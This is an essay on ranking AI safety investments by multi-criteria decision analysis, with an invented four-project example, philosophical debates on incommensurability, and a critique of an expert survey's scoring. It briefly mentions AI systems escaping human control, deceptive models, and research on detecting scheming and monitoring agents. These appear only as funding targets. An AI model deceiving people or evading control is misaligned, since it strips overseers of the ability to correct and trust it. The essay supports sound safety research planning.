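# Ranking AI safety investments when their benefits share no common measure

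## What is being ranked, and why do the benefits share no unit?

An AI safety investment is money, staff time, computing power or accepted delay committed to reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Foundations, governments and AI companies all make such investments, and each has more proposals than it can fund, so it has to rank them. The proposals promise different kinds of benefit. One would make it less likely that people lose control of an advanced AI system, another would keep criminals from using today's systems in attacks, and a third would mainly teach decision-makers something they need to know next year. These benefits have no common unit and no accepted rate for trading one against another. Criteria like this are called incommensurable.

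Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, deals with such choices. *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena* (Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to help people compare alternatives that have conflicting objectives and impacts that share no common measure. The paper's main worked example is planning power lines. The vocabulary applies to AI safety with little change, but there is much less evidence behind the scores.

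### Who ranks, and what they choose among

A grantmaker ranks AI safety projects by allocating money among them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40 million over five months in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which covered 21 research areas, with typical grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund, and shortlisted 101. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the developer OpenAI, names four areas that a new programme will fund first: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, human control of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that programme, whose budget thus covers both indoor air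 cleaning and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend).

A developer can also allocate resources other than money. It can move engineers from a product to the protection of its models, give computing power to safety researchers, or delay a release for another month of testing. That delay appears in no grant budget, but it may be the largest sacrifice of all. Some organisations rank investments both as funders and as developers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project for work outside the large laboratories, in addition to the safety research it runs itself.

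Researchers disagree about which projects count as AI safety work, and so about which ones belong in the ranking. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which a research project counts if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper contrasts this with two narrower uses of the term in the field, one that reserves it for catastrophic risks from future systems and one that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Under the broad definition, work on biased algorithms or privacy competes for the same money as work on rogue AI, and a funder has to judge each on its merits. A definition limited to catastrophic risks would exclude the work on bias and privacy before any projects were scored.

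The broad definition seems the better starting point for ranking, because a narrower one would build in priorities without stating them. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by what projects aim at, and a project can aim at safety and achieve nothing. For ranking, a safety benefit is therefore the reduction in harm that a project can be expected to bring about, whether or not the project is labeled as safety work.

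### The criteria that recur

Loss-of-control risk is the chance that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. Open Philanthropy organised its whole call around this risk. Misuse risk is the chance that people use AI systems to cause harm, for example by designing pathogens or attacking power grids.

Knowledge that informs later decisions is a different kind of benefit. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a new research nonprofit, commits to either speeding up progress on alignment or finding evidence that shows why alignment is hard. That evidence would not make any AI system safer by itself, but it would still be worth paying for if it led developers or governments to change course.

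Speed matters because safety research is needed by a certain date, even if nobody knows when that is. Resolution says it was founded partly because superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, perhaps before alignment is ready. Yet Open Philanthropy concedes that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. Slowness can do more than lower a project's score for speed, because if the results arrive after the systems they were meant for, the project's other benefits shrink towards nothing.

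The last criterion usually counts against a project, because safety research can make AI systems more capable and so bring the dangers closer. For example, Open Philanthropy hopes research on the insides of models will have practical uses, including capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators need that technique to test for dangerous skills, but it would also be useful to product teams.

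AISI assessed its applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Most of these criteria concern how likely a project is to succeed. They don't cover what kind of good it would do if it succeeded, and it is these different kinds of good that are hard to measure in a common unit.

### Why control, misuse and knowledge resist one unit

The natural measure for loss of control is a change in probability. An irreversible loss of control would happen only once, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. A project might change that probability by a fraction of a percentage point, which no later observation could confirm. Misuse comes as many events of very different sizes, from frauds to attempted mass killings. Analysts can count the smaller ones, so the natural measure is incidents or victims per year. Knowledge has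 no natural measure, because its value depends on the decisions it changes, and these vary with who learns the result and what they are free to do about it. For example, a test result showing that a model can help with a biological weapon is very valuable if the developer would otherwise have released the model without safeguards, but nearly worthless if the developer had already decided to withhold it.

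Better forecasts would not give the benefits a common unit. Suppose a funder knows for certain that one project reduces the chance of a permanent loss of control by a tenth of a percentage point and that another prevents forty serious cyberattacks. She still has to decide how much of one benefit is worth how much of the other. That decision is partly moral because it depends, for instance, on how much weight she gives the loss of future generations on top of the deaths of people now alive.

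One attempt at a common yardstick is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research, and defined severe harm as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. This definition is better read as a threshold than as a price, which would put a life at $100 million. It lets respondents with different backgrounds discuss the same class of events, but it does not distinguish an accident that kills 200 people from one that kills everybody.

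An obvious objection is that the benefits do share a unit, because every criterion matters only through its effect on lives or on the probability of catastrophe. On this view, loss of control is bad because people would die or lose their future, misuse is bad because people get hurt, and knowledge is good because it prevents one or the other.

Standard practice partly supports the reply. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, advises analysts to base criteria on what they need, not on the means of getting it. For example, a training centre should be judged on its capacity, not its number of trainers. Like the trainers, knowledge seems to be much more a means than a need. Gallazzi and colleagues also warn against double counting. If knowledge is valuable only because it lowers the risk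 of losing control, a funder who scores both counts one benefit twice. The funder can avoid this by scoring only a project's direct effects under loss of control, and only its effects through better later choices under knowledge.

The reply establishes that a common unit may exist in principle. It leaves open whether anyone can reliably convert real projects into that unit, and whether everyone with a say in the budget would accept the moral part of the conversion rate.

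### An invented example

Suppose a funder has four candidate investments, each costing $10 million. The sum is realistic, though closer to the budget of a whole programme than to a single grant. O'Brien and colleagues asked about spending $10 million over two years, and the Astralis Foundation expects to divide around $10 million under *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) among projects on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

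The candidates are evaluations of dangerous capabilities, interpretability research, security of model weights, and a research fellowship. The evaluations test whether a model can, for example, give usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. Its rationale, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, is that knowing the procedure a model follows makes its behaviour easier to predict and steer. Security protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The fellowship pays newcomers to train and work in the field.

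The funder scores each candidate on three criteria. On every criterion, 0 means no effect and 100 means the best that $10 million could plausibly achieve.

| Investment ($10 million each) | Loss of control | Misuse | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Interpretability | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Security of model weights | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Research fellowship | 35 | 60 | 50 |

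All the scores are invented. The table omits speed and effects on capabilities because the four projects are assumed not to differ in them, though real projects would. It also omits cost, which is the same for all four.

The score of 80 for interpretability is compatible with the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, whose respondents rated several kinds of deep model understanding, and several kinds of security engineering, as highly important but not tractable for $10 million in two years. The score means that interpretability is among the best uses of that sum against loss of control, but even the best use may achieve little.

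### What arithmetic the scores allow

Whether it makes sense to add up each row depends on what kind of scale the numbers come from. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the usual classification, which sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they represent.

| Scale | Changes that preserve it | What one may compare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
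| Ordinal | any that keep the order | which is greater; medians | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | differences; averages | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | ratios as well | length, duration |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero: 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Equal differences stay equal, since the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are both 18 degrees Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the general principle, which is to use only those statistics that stay the same when one legitimate way of assigning the numbers replaces another.

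Not all statisticians accept this as a rule. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to design statistical software, because they think this ignores old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and asked only for caution about the conclusions. For rankings, however, a narrow version of the principle is hard to reject, because if relabeling the scale reverses the order of two projects, that order came from the labels.

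In the expert survey, for example, O'Brien and colleagues coded agreement from 1 to 5 and multiplied the average for importance by the average for tractability. Multiplication presupposes a true zero, but the choice to code "strongly disagree" as 1 rather than 0 is arbitrary. An area with averages of 5 and 1 has a product of 5 and ranks above an area with averages of 2 and 2, which has a product of 4. Coding the same answers from 0 to 4 changes the products to 0 and 1, which reverses the order. The survey's five highest-ranked areas, however, keep their order under the new coding.

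In the invented example, a score of zero means no effect. If the funder has placed the scores in true proportion, each column is a ratio scale, and interpretability does twice as much against loss of control as evaluations do. But expert guesses may not be accurate enough to support that reading. It is safer to follow the Government Analysis Function's recommendation for scores from 0 to 100, which is to treat the differences between scores as meaningful but not to read a doubled score as twice the benefit.

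Neither reading allows scores to be compared across columns. The 100 for misuse and the 100 for knowledge each mark the best that $10 million could do in that column, but the two need not be worth the same. Gallazzi and colleagues make the same point about partial scores in general and conclude that one cannot simply add them. In the example, adding the scores puts interpretability first with 180, then evaluations with 170, the fellowship with 145 and weight security with 130. If the funder marks misuse out of 200 instead of 100, with no change of opinion about any project, evaluations lead with 240, followed by weight security with 220 and the fellowship with 205, and interpretability drops from first to last with 190. Adding raw scores assumes that full marks are worth the same in every column, and weights make that assumption explicit.

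### Dominance and compensation

Some comparisons need no such assumption. Option B dominates option A if B is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If *v*ᵢ(A) is the score of option A on criterion *i*, this means that *v*ᵢ(B) ≥ *v*ᵢ(A) for every *i*, with strict inequality for at least one. Checking for dominance only requires knowing how the two options rank on each criterion, so it works even on ordinal scales. Relabelling the scores doesn't change the result as long as their order is preserved.

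Evaluations dominate the fellowship because they score higher on all three criteria: 40 against 35 on loss of control, 70 against 60 on misuse, and 60 against 50 on knowledge. Neither option dominates in the other five pairs. Interpretability scores higher than each of its rivals on loss of control and knowledge, but lower on misuse. Weight security scores higher than both evaluations and the fellowship on misuse, but lower on the other two criteria. The scores alone therefore do not order the options in these five pairs, though this does not yet make them incomparable in the strict sense, which requires that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

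Even the one settled pair, in which evaluations dominate the fellowship, rests on margins of 5, 10 and 10 points, well within what two honest experts might disagree about. The result also holds only for the criteria in the table. If the table included the number of trained researchers five years from now, the fellowship would probably score higher on that criterion and no longer be dominated. The Government Analysis Function warns against striking out dominated options before cost is included in the comparison, but that isn't a concern here because the prices are equal. A dominated option can still be worth buying. A funder with $20 million might pay for both evaluations and the fellowship, since dominance only rules out choosing the fellowship in place of evaluations.

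To order the remaining pairs, the funder has to decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Methods that allow this are called compensatory, and the standard example is the weighted sum, which can let interpretability's scores of 80 and 90 outweigh its 10 on misuse. In a non-compensatory method, high scores on other criteria cannot make up for a bad enough score. Outranking methods, which compare options in pairs, were developed for such cases.

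The Government Analysis Function mentions a simpler device, an absolute minimum that an option must reach on each criterion before any scores are added up. A minimum of 20 eliminates interpretability, which scores too low on misuse, and weight security, which scores too low on knowledge. Of the two remaining options, evaluations dominate the fellowship. A funder who sets this minimum would therefore fund evaluations, while one who sums the scores as they stand would fund interpretability, even though they agree on every number in the table. A minimum only partly helps someone who rejects compensation, because a weighted sum still lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another among the options that meet the minimum.

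## When can two safety investments truly not be ranked?

In the invented example, dominance shows only that evaluations are better than the fellowship. A funder may be unable to rank interpretability against evaluations because she lacks facts, because the criteria have no common unit, or because the projects themselves are incomparable. These situations may feel much the same to her, but they call for different responses.

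### Unknown facts, missing units and incomparable options

If the funder lacks facts, more evidence would help. For example, she may not know whether interpretability research will ever produce a tool that catches a deceptive model, but would rank the two projects at once if she knew. A pilot study may then be more useful than a quick decision.

Two investments whose benefits share no common unit can still be ranked, even when neither dominates the other. Suppose another project scores 41 on loss of control, 10 on misuse and 10 on knowledge. It beats evaluations by one point on loss of control but trails by 60 on misuse and 50 on knowledge. Almost any funder would prefer evaluations, because they come out ahead at every exchange rate she finds plausible. A funder who gives loss of control absolute priority would prefer the other project, so she can rank the two as well.

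Two options are incomparable in the strict sense if neither is better and they are not equally good. They could remain so even for a funder who knew every relevant fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options "incommensurable" and reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation holds at all. It also points out that having several values does not by itself make options incomparable. Whether two options can be ranked also depends on the respect in which they are compared. Interpretability is plainly better than evaluations as a source of knowledge, but it is hard to say which project does more for safety overall.

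### The small-improvement argument

Incomparable options and equally good ones both leave a chooser without a preference. To tell them apart, she can improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes better than the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed this test in 1986, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), treat it as the origin of the modern debate.

Suppose the evaluations team finds a way to add some test scenarios at no extra cost, which raises its misuse score from 70 to 75 and changes nothing else. The argument then runs:

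1. Neither interpretability nor evaluations is better than the other.
2. The improved evaluations are better than the original ones.
3. The improved evaluations are still not better than interpretability.
4. Therefore interpretability and the original evaluations were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If two parcels weigh the same, adding a coin to one makes it heavier than the other. A funder who thought the projects were exactly tied would have to switch to evaluations once the extra scenarios were added, but many people in her position would not.

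Steps 1 and 3 are judgements about value, and the argument doesn't work for a funder who rejects them. If five extra points settle her choice, the projects may well have been tied. The improvement also has to be small. If evaluations scored 95 on every criterion, they would dominate interpretability, and she would no longer hesitate.

Decision theorists describe the same pattern in terms of preferences. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and incomplete if some pairs leave a gap. Indifference disappears when either option improves slightly, whereas a gap can survive. (Ranges of probability can open gaps of the same kind.)

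### Four explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation is that one project is better or the two are equal, and the funder doesn't know which. This would produce her pattern of judgements, because someone who thinks either project could be much better will still be unsure after one of them gains five points. In AI safety, where the scores are mostly guesses, ignorance must explain many of these cases.

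But ignorance doesn't seem to explain everything. Andersson and Herlitz object that in the standard examples further study and expert advice would not help. The funder can test this by assuming that every score in the table is exactly right. If she still can't rank the two projects, missing facts about them are not the cause. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that she doesn't know the correct exchange rate between the benefits. That is possible, but it is hard to see what would make one precise rate correct and a slightly different one wrong.

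John Broome therefore explains the gap by vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), he argues that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Counting a person's hairs won't settle whether they are bald if they are a borderline case. Broome analyses a vague word through its sharpenings, the precise meanings people could give it, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

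Weights give a simple model of this. A weight fixes how much a point on one criterion counts in the total, so each exact set of weights can serve as one sharpening of "better for safety overall". Suppose the funder can defend any weight for misuse between 30% and 45%, and splits the remainder equally between the other two criteria. The weighted totals at three points in that range are:

| Weight on misuse | Interpretability | Evaluations | Improved evaluations |
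|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| 36% | 58.0 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| 45% | 51.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |

Interpretability ranks higher at a misuse weight of 30% and evaluations rank higher at 45%, so neither is definitely better, even with the extra scenarios. Those scenarios do lower the weight at which the order flips, from about 37% to 35%, so the improved project is better than interpretability on more sharpenings than the original was. Broome considers this gradation an advantage of his account, because a better version of a project ought to have a stronger claim even inside the borderline zone. In this model, evaluations would need a misuse score above about 92 to rank higher at every weight in the range.

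If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument has a faulty premise. Step 1 requires it to be false that interpretability is better than evaluations, but it may be neither true nor false. Gustafsson (2013) rejects the argument for this reason. Broome once used a formal principle about borderline cases to argue, more ambitiously, that vagueness rules out any other kind of gap. He now concedes that the principle has counterexamples, and relies instead on gradation and on how well vagueness explains sequences of choices.

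Ruth Chang's main objection, in her own chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, is that a decree doesn't settle a hard comparison the way it settles a borderline case. Once people stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, nothing remains to be asked, but a funder who arbitrarily sets the misuse weight at 40% gets a winner without finding out which project is better. Chang adds that high stakes don't explain the difference, because decreeing that one of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful doesn't settle that question either. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Broome. His account describes the pattern of the funder's judgements very well, but it makes the funder's problem look more like a question about words than it feels to someone with $10 million to spend.

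Raz drew a more radical conclusion from his test, that the two options are incomparable and no evidence or careful definition would reveal how they compare. Chang challenges this with a chaining argument. Suppose we lower the interpretability project's score for loss of control from 80 to 40, one point at a time, and then lower its score for knowledge from 90 to 60 in the same way. After 70 steps it scores 40, 10 and 60, and evaluations dominate it, so the two are now comparable. If the original project is incomparable with evaluations, one of those steps must have made them comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small change on a single criterion could do that, and infers that the original pair was comparable all along.

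Yet neither project was better, and they were not equal. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides one being better, worse or equal: they can be "on a par". Chang's best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Her *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that parity cannot be represented by giving each option a range of values where a single number would be too exact.

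The chain is the weak point of Chang's argument. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but repeating that reasoning often enough leads to calling a single grain a heap. Likewise, each of the 70 steps may seem to preserve comparability with evaluations, even though the project at one end is comparable with them and the project at the other end is not. Without the chain, Chang can still say that the funder's judgement feels like a comparison, but she has lost her main argument that it must be one.

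For a funder, ignorance is the explanation to test first, because it is the only one of the four that further research on the projects could remove. She can test it without new research by assuming the scores are exact and checking whether she still hesitates. If she does, the vagueness account is probably the most useful, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because it lets her see how close a project is to being definitely better and how large an improvement would get it there.

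### Choosing when no option is best

The funder still has to spend the money or decide not to. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. His answer depends on distinguishing optimal options from maximal ones, as he also does in *Reason and Justice*. An option *x* is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal when some pairs of options are incomparable.

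If the funder ranks projects only by dominance, none of her four projects is optimal, meaning at least as good as every other. For instance, neither interpretability nor evaluations is at least as good as the other. But interpretability, evaluations and weight security are all maximal, meaning that no other project is better. The fellowship is not maximal, because evaluations are better.

A finite list always contains at least one maximal option, provided that "better than" never runs in a circle. A funder can start with any project and move to a better one whenever there is one. No project can come up twice, so the search must end at a project that nothing beats. A funder who asks only for a maximal option therefore always has a permissible choice. A funder who insists on an optimal one may end up like Buridan's ass, which in the legend starved because it had no reason to prefer either of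 two piles of hay. If each of the three maximal projects is better than leaving the $10 million in the bank, then waiting is not maximal, and she should pick one of the three. Some outranking methods likewise classify certain pairs as incomparable.

Chang disagrees. She holds that a choice is objectively rational only if some positive relation between the options supports it. She thinks the funder can choose rationally between two projects that are on a par, but not between two that are truly incomparable. Raz sees less of a problem, because the funder has good reasons for each project and so acts on reasons whichever she picks. Chang also thinks that people can create new reasons by committing themselves. A foundation that commits to interpretability, and hires and plans accordingly, may gain a new reason to stay with it.

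### Money pumps and the memory of past choices

Choosing a maximal option can go wrong when several choices follow one another. The classic warning is about a person whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. She now has what she started with but less money, and she could make the same trades again.

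Incomplete preferences can lead to the same result. Suppose the funder has promised her $10 million to the improved evaluations. A colleague suggests switching to interpretability, which is permissible because neither project is better. A month later, someone suggests switching back to evaluations, but without the extra scenarios. That is permissible for the same reason. The funder now has the original evaluations when she could have kept the improved ones, which she considers better. If she pays $50,000 to restore the scenarios, she is funding the project she started with and has $50,000 less. Gustafsson thinks such arguments show that rationality requires complete preferences.

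The charge is weaker here than against circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences wants to make every trade, while the funder's preferences merely allow her to make both switches. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the improved evaluations for interpretability, she refuses to switch to the original evaluations.

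Such a policy need not complete her preferences, even though she now acts as if she preferred interpretability to evaluations. A discussion of *Why Not Subagents* on the forum LessWrong makes this point about a related policy, the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows the rule behaves as if its preferences were complete only where a series of trades threatens a loss. Elsewhere it may choose either of the same two options, so no single scale of value describes its behaviour. This protection against loss works only if the agent looks beyond the trade in front of it.

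On the vagueness view, by contrast, the funder definitely made a mistake in at least one of the two switches, even if nothing determines which. In the model above, the first switch was a mistake if misuse deserves a weight above 35%, because the improved evaluations are then better than interpretability. The second was a mistake if misuse deserves less than about 37%. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions. Broome draws the same conclusion about a student who twice has to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, but he does not infer that the first choice binds the second. Someone who has come to regret the first choice may reasonably reverse it and accept some loss.

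That seems right for funders as well, and it is a reason not to apply the memory policy mechanically. A committee that has learned something new about interpretability since the spring should be free to change course, but it should at least know what it turned down and why. The people who approve the second switch are often not the people who approved the first, so an organisation needs written records of rejected proposals to follow the policy.

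### A small sure gain

In the switching case, a series of choices that each looked harmless did damage. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) presents a puzzle that arises within a single choice when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the funder can pay her $10 million into either of two funds, North or South, and a coin toss then decides which project each fund supports. A donor has promised North a little extra money, enough to raise the misuse score of whichever project it supports by one point.

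| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| North | interpretability, plus the extra | evaluations, plus the extra |
| South | evaluations | interpretability |

North seems better because both funds give the funder an even chance of supporting either project, and only North adds an improvement. If the coin lands heads, North delivers slightly improved interpretability and South delivers evaluations, and the funder does not prefer the first to the second. If it lands tails, North delivers slightly improved evaluations and South delivers interpretability, and again she has no preference. She therefore knows before the toss that she won't prefer what North delivers, so it is unclear why she should prefer North now.

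Hare says she should take the sugar, meaning the small sure extra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still little consensus about whether he is right. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints, so anyone who allows such preferences has to give up at least one of them.

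The funder should probably give up the principle that counts against North, which is that she should have no preference between two prospects if she would have none in each possible outcome. If she can't rank her projects because of vagueness or because she doesn't know the right weights, she loses nothing by giving it up. For any exact weight on misuse, North's average total over heads and tails exceeds South's by that weight times one point, which is 0.3 points at 30% and 0.45 at 45%. North is therefore better than South at every exact weight, even though neither project is better than the other at every weight. The argument against North remains strong only on views like those of Raz and Chang, where no hidden or borderline ranking lies behind her inability to rank the projects. Even then, the difficulty of comparing two good projects seems a poor reason to refuse the donor's money.

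## How do funders and developers rank safety work today?

Grantmakers in AI safety mostly rank proposals by informal judgement. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that they usually combine personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They use calculations less than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy, and often only for narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass. A few funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, combine several people's judgements by formula. The guide is better evidence of how grantmakers work than of how well they choose, because it draws on interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer.

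Coefficient gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, but its grantmakers say staff time often limits how much they can spend. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year.

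If money is left over, grantmakers are limited more by time than by dollars, which can change how they rank proposals. Suppose a $5 million project and a $500,000 project each take 40 hours to investigate, and the smaller one does twice as much good per dollar. The larger one does five times as much good per hour of investigation, so a grantmaker short of time should rank it first.

Ranking also requires a list of options, and grantmakers come up with some of those options themselves. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy run a fellowship alongside its research, an idea he would not have found by ranking the proposals he already had. The institute had considered a fellowship before, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

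### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping that do the most good, often compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how easily further work makes progress on it, and neglectedness is how little work it already gets. Put like this, the factors are only a checklist. They become a formula if each is a ratio:

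| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars |

When a funder multiplies the three, the middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending the theft of model weights would do 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $50 million a year on the problem, and that a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.2% of it. An extra $1 million would be a 2% increase, so it would solve 0.4% of the problem and do 4 units of good. If the world already spent $500 million a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.2% increase and would do only 0.4 units of good.

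The terms cancel only if the funder keeps to these definitions. Funders often mistakenly judge tractability by how much progress an extra $1 million would buy. That figure already reflects how crowded the field is, since it is 0.4% in the field with $50 million and 0.04% in the field with $500 million. A funder who then multiplies it by neglectedness makes the smaller field look a hundred times better, when it is only ten times better.

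A funder could make the same mistake in the invented example with four projects. The scores there describe what $10 million would achieve, so they already account for tractability and neglectedness. Marking interpretability down again for being difficult would count the difficulty twice.

Neglectedness is also weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation above treats tractability as the same at both levels of spending, so it assumes that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. This isn't true of some work. A half-finished secure data centre protects nothing, for example, so the first dollars may achieve less than later ones. A field may also be neglected because others considered it and decided against it. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that earlier funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons, though it adds that philanthropy is not an efficient market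 and that funders miss many good opportunities.

More fundamentally, the formula assumes a common measure of "good done" without providing one. A funder comparing a project to prevent misuse with one to prevent loss of control needs an exchange rate between their benefits before she can fill in the first row of the table. Explicit cost-effectiveness models try to supply that rate.

### A survey that multiplied ratings

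The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the clearest attempt to apply this kind of reasoning across technical safety research. It covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

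Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's central problems and using the solutions would significantly lower the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses). The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two average ratings to get a score they call "promise", which has a maximum of 25 (5 × 5).

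The survey has no separate rating for neglectedness, but the tractability question covers it indirectly. Because that question fixes a sum of money, a respondent who thinks an area already has plenty of funding should give a lower answer for that area.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
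| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Respondents generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. By the paper's count, six of the top ten areas improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while classic questions about why deep learning works ranked last. This pattern is more reliable than any single area's rank. The top area's rank is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have ranked third, and with a "neutral" it would have ranked sixth.

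Strength of agreement is also a poor measure of how much an area would reduce risk. Suppose one area would certainly cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth and another would certainly cut it by half. A respondent who considers both reductions significant should strongly agree in both cases, so the two areas would be recorded as equally important.

The product also doesn't subtract anything for harm. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would speed up their development and so offset the safety benefit. A funder who shares that worry has to account for it separately.

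The ranking omits many kinds of safety work. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance research by design, and they dropped 29 technical areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A funder who accepts the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend can't conclude that privacy work ranks low, because it wasn't ranked. The research fellowship in the invented example would also be unranked.

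The survey's most useful finding for a large funder is that some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. The summary gives the number of these areas as eight, although the table of the largest gaps has nine. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the software supply chain averaged 4.57 and 3.00, and protecting model weights and the keys that unlock them averaged 4.50 and 3.25. The others include research on how language models reason and on eliciting knowledge from models.

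O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs more money and time, and they recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years for the security areas. That is a reasonable reading, since a low rating may only mean that $10 million is too little. But nobody asked the respondents what $100 million would do, and some areas may be hard however much is spent.

### How the labels change the order

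The order of multiplied ratings depends on how the answers are numbered, even when the ratings are less extreme than 5 and 1. An area with average ratings of 5 and 2 has a product of 10 and ranks just above an area with 3 and 3.3, whose product is 9.9. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the products become 4 and 4.6, and the second area ranks higher.

A little algebra explains which areas lose. Moving from labels of 1 to 5 to labels of 0 to 4 changes the product *ab* into

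(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) = *ab* − (*a* + *b*) + 1.

Each area's product therefore falls by one less than the sum of its two ratings. If two areas have nearly the same product, the one with more uneven ratings has the larger sum, so its product falls more.

In the survey's full results, some rankings change if the labels run from 0 to 4. Research on how language models reason, and where that reasoning fails, ranks 12th with averages of 5.00 and 3.50, whose product is 17.5. Research on evaluation methods and metrics ranks 14th with averages of 4.14 and 4.20, whose product is 17.4. With labels from 0 to 4, the products are 10.0 and about 10.06, so evaluation methods move ahead. Access control and interface hardening, which respondents thought important but hard, falls from 44th place to 48th.

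These shifts are too small, and too few people rated the areas involved, to justify moving any money. But they show that numbering the answers from 0 rather than from 1 lowers the ranking of lopsided areas, such as security engineering. The choice of labels therefore determines, without anyone having intended it, how heavily the ranking penalises an area for being difficult.

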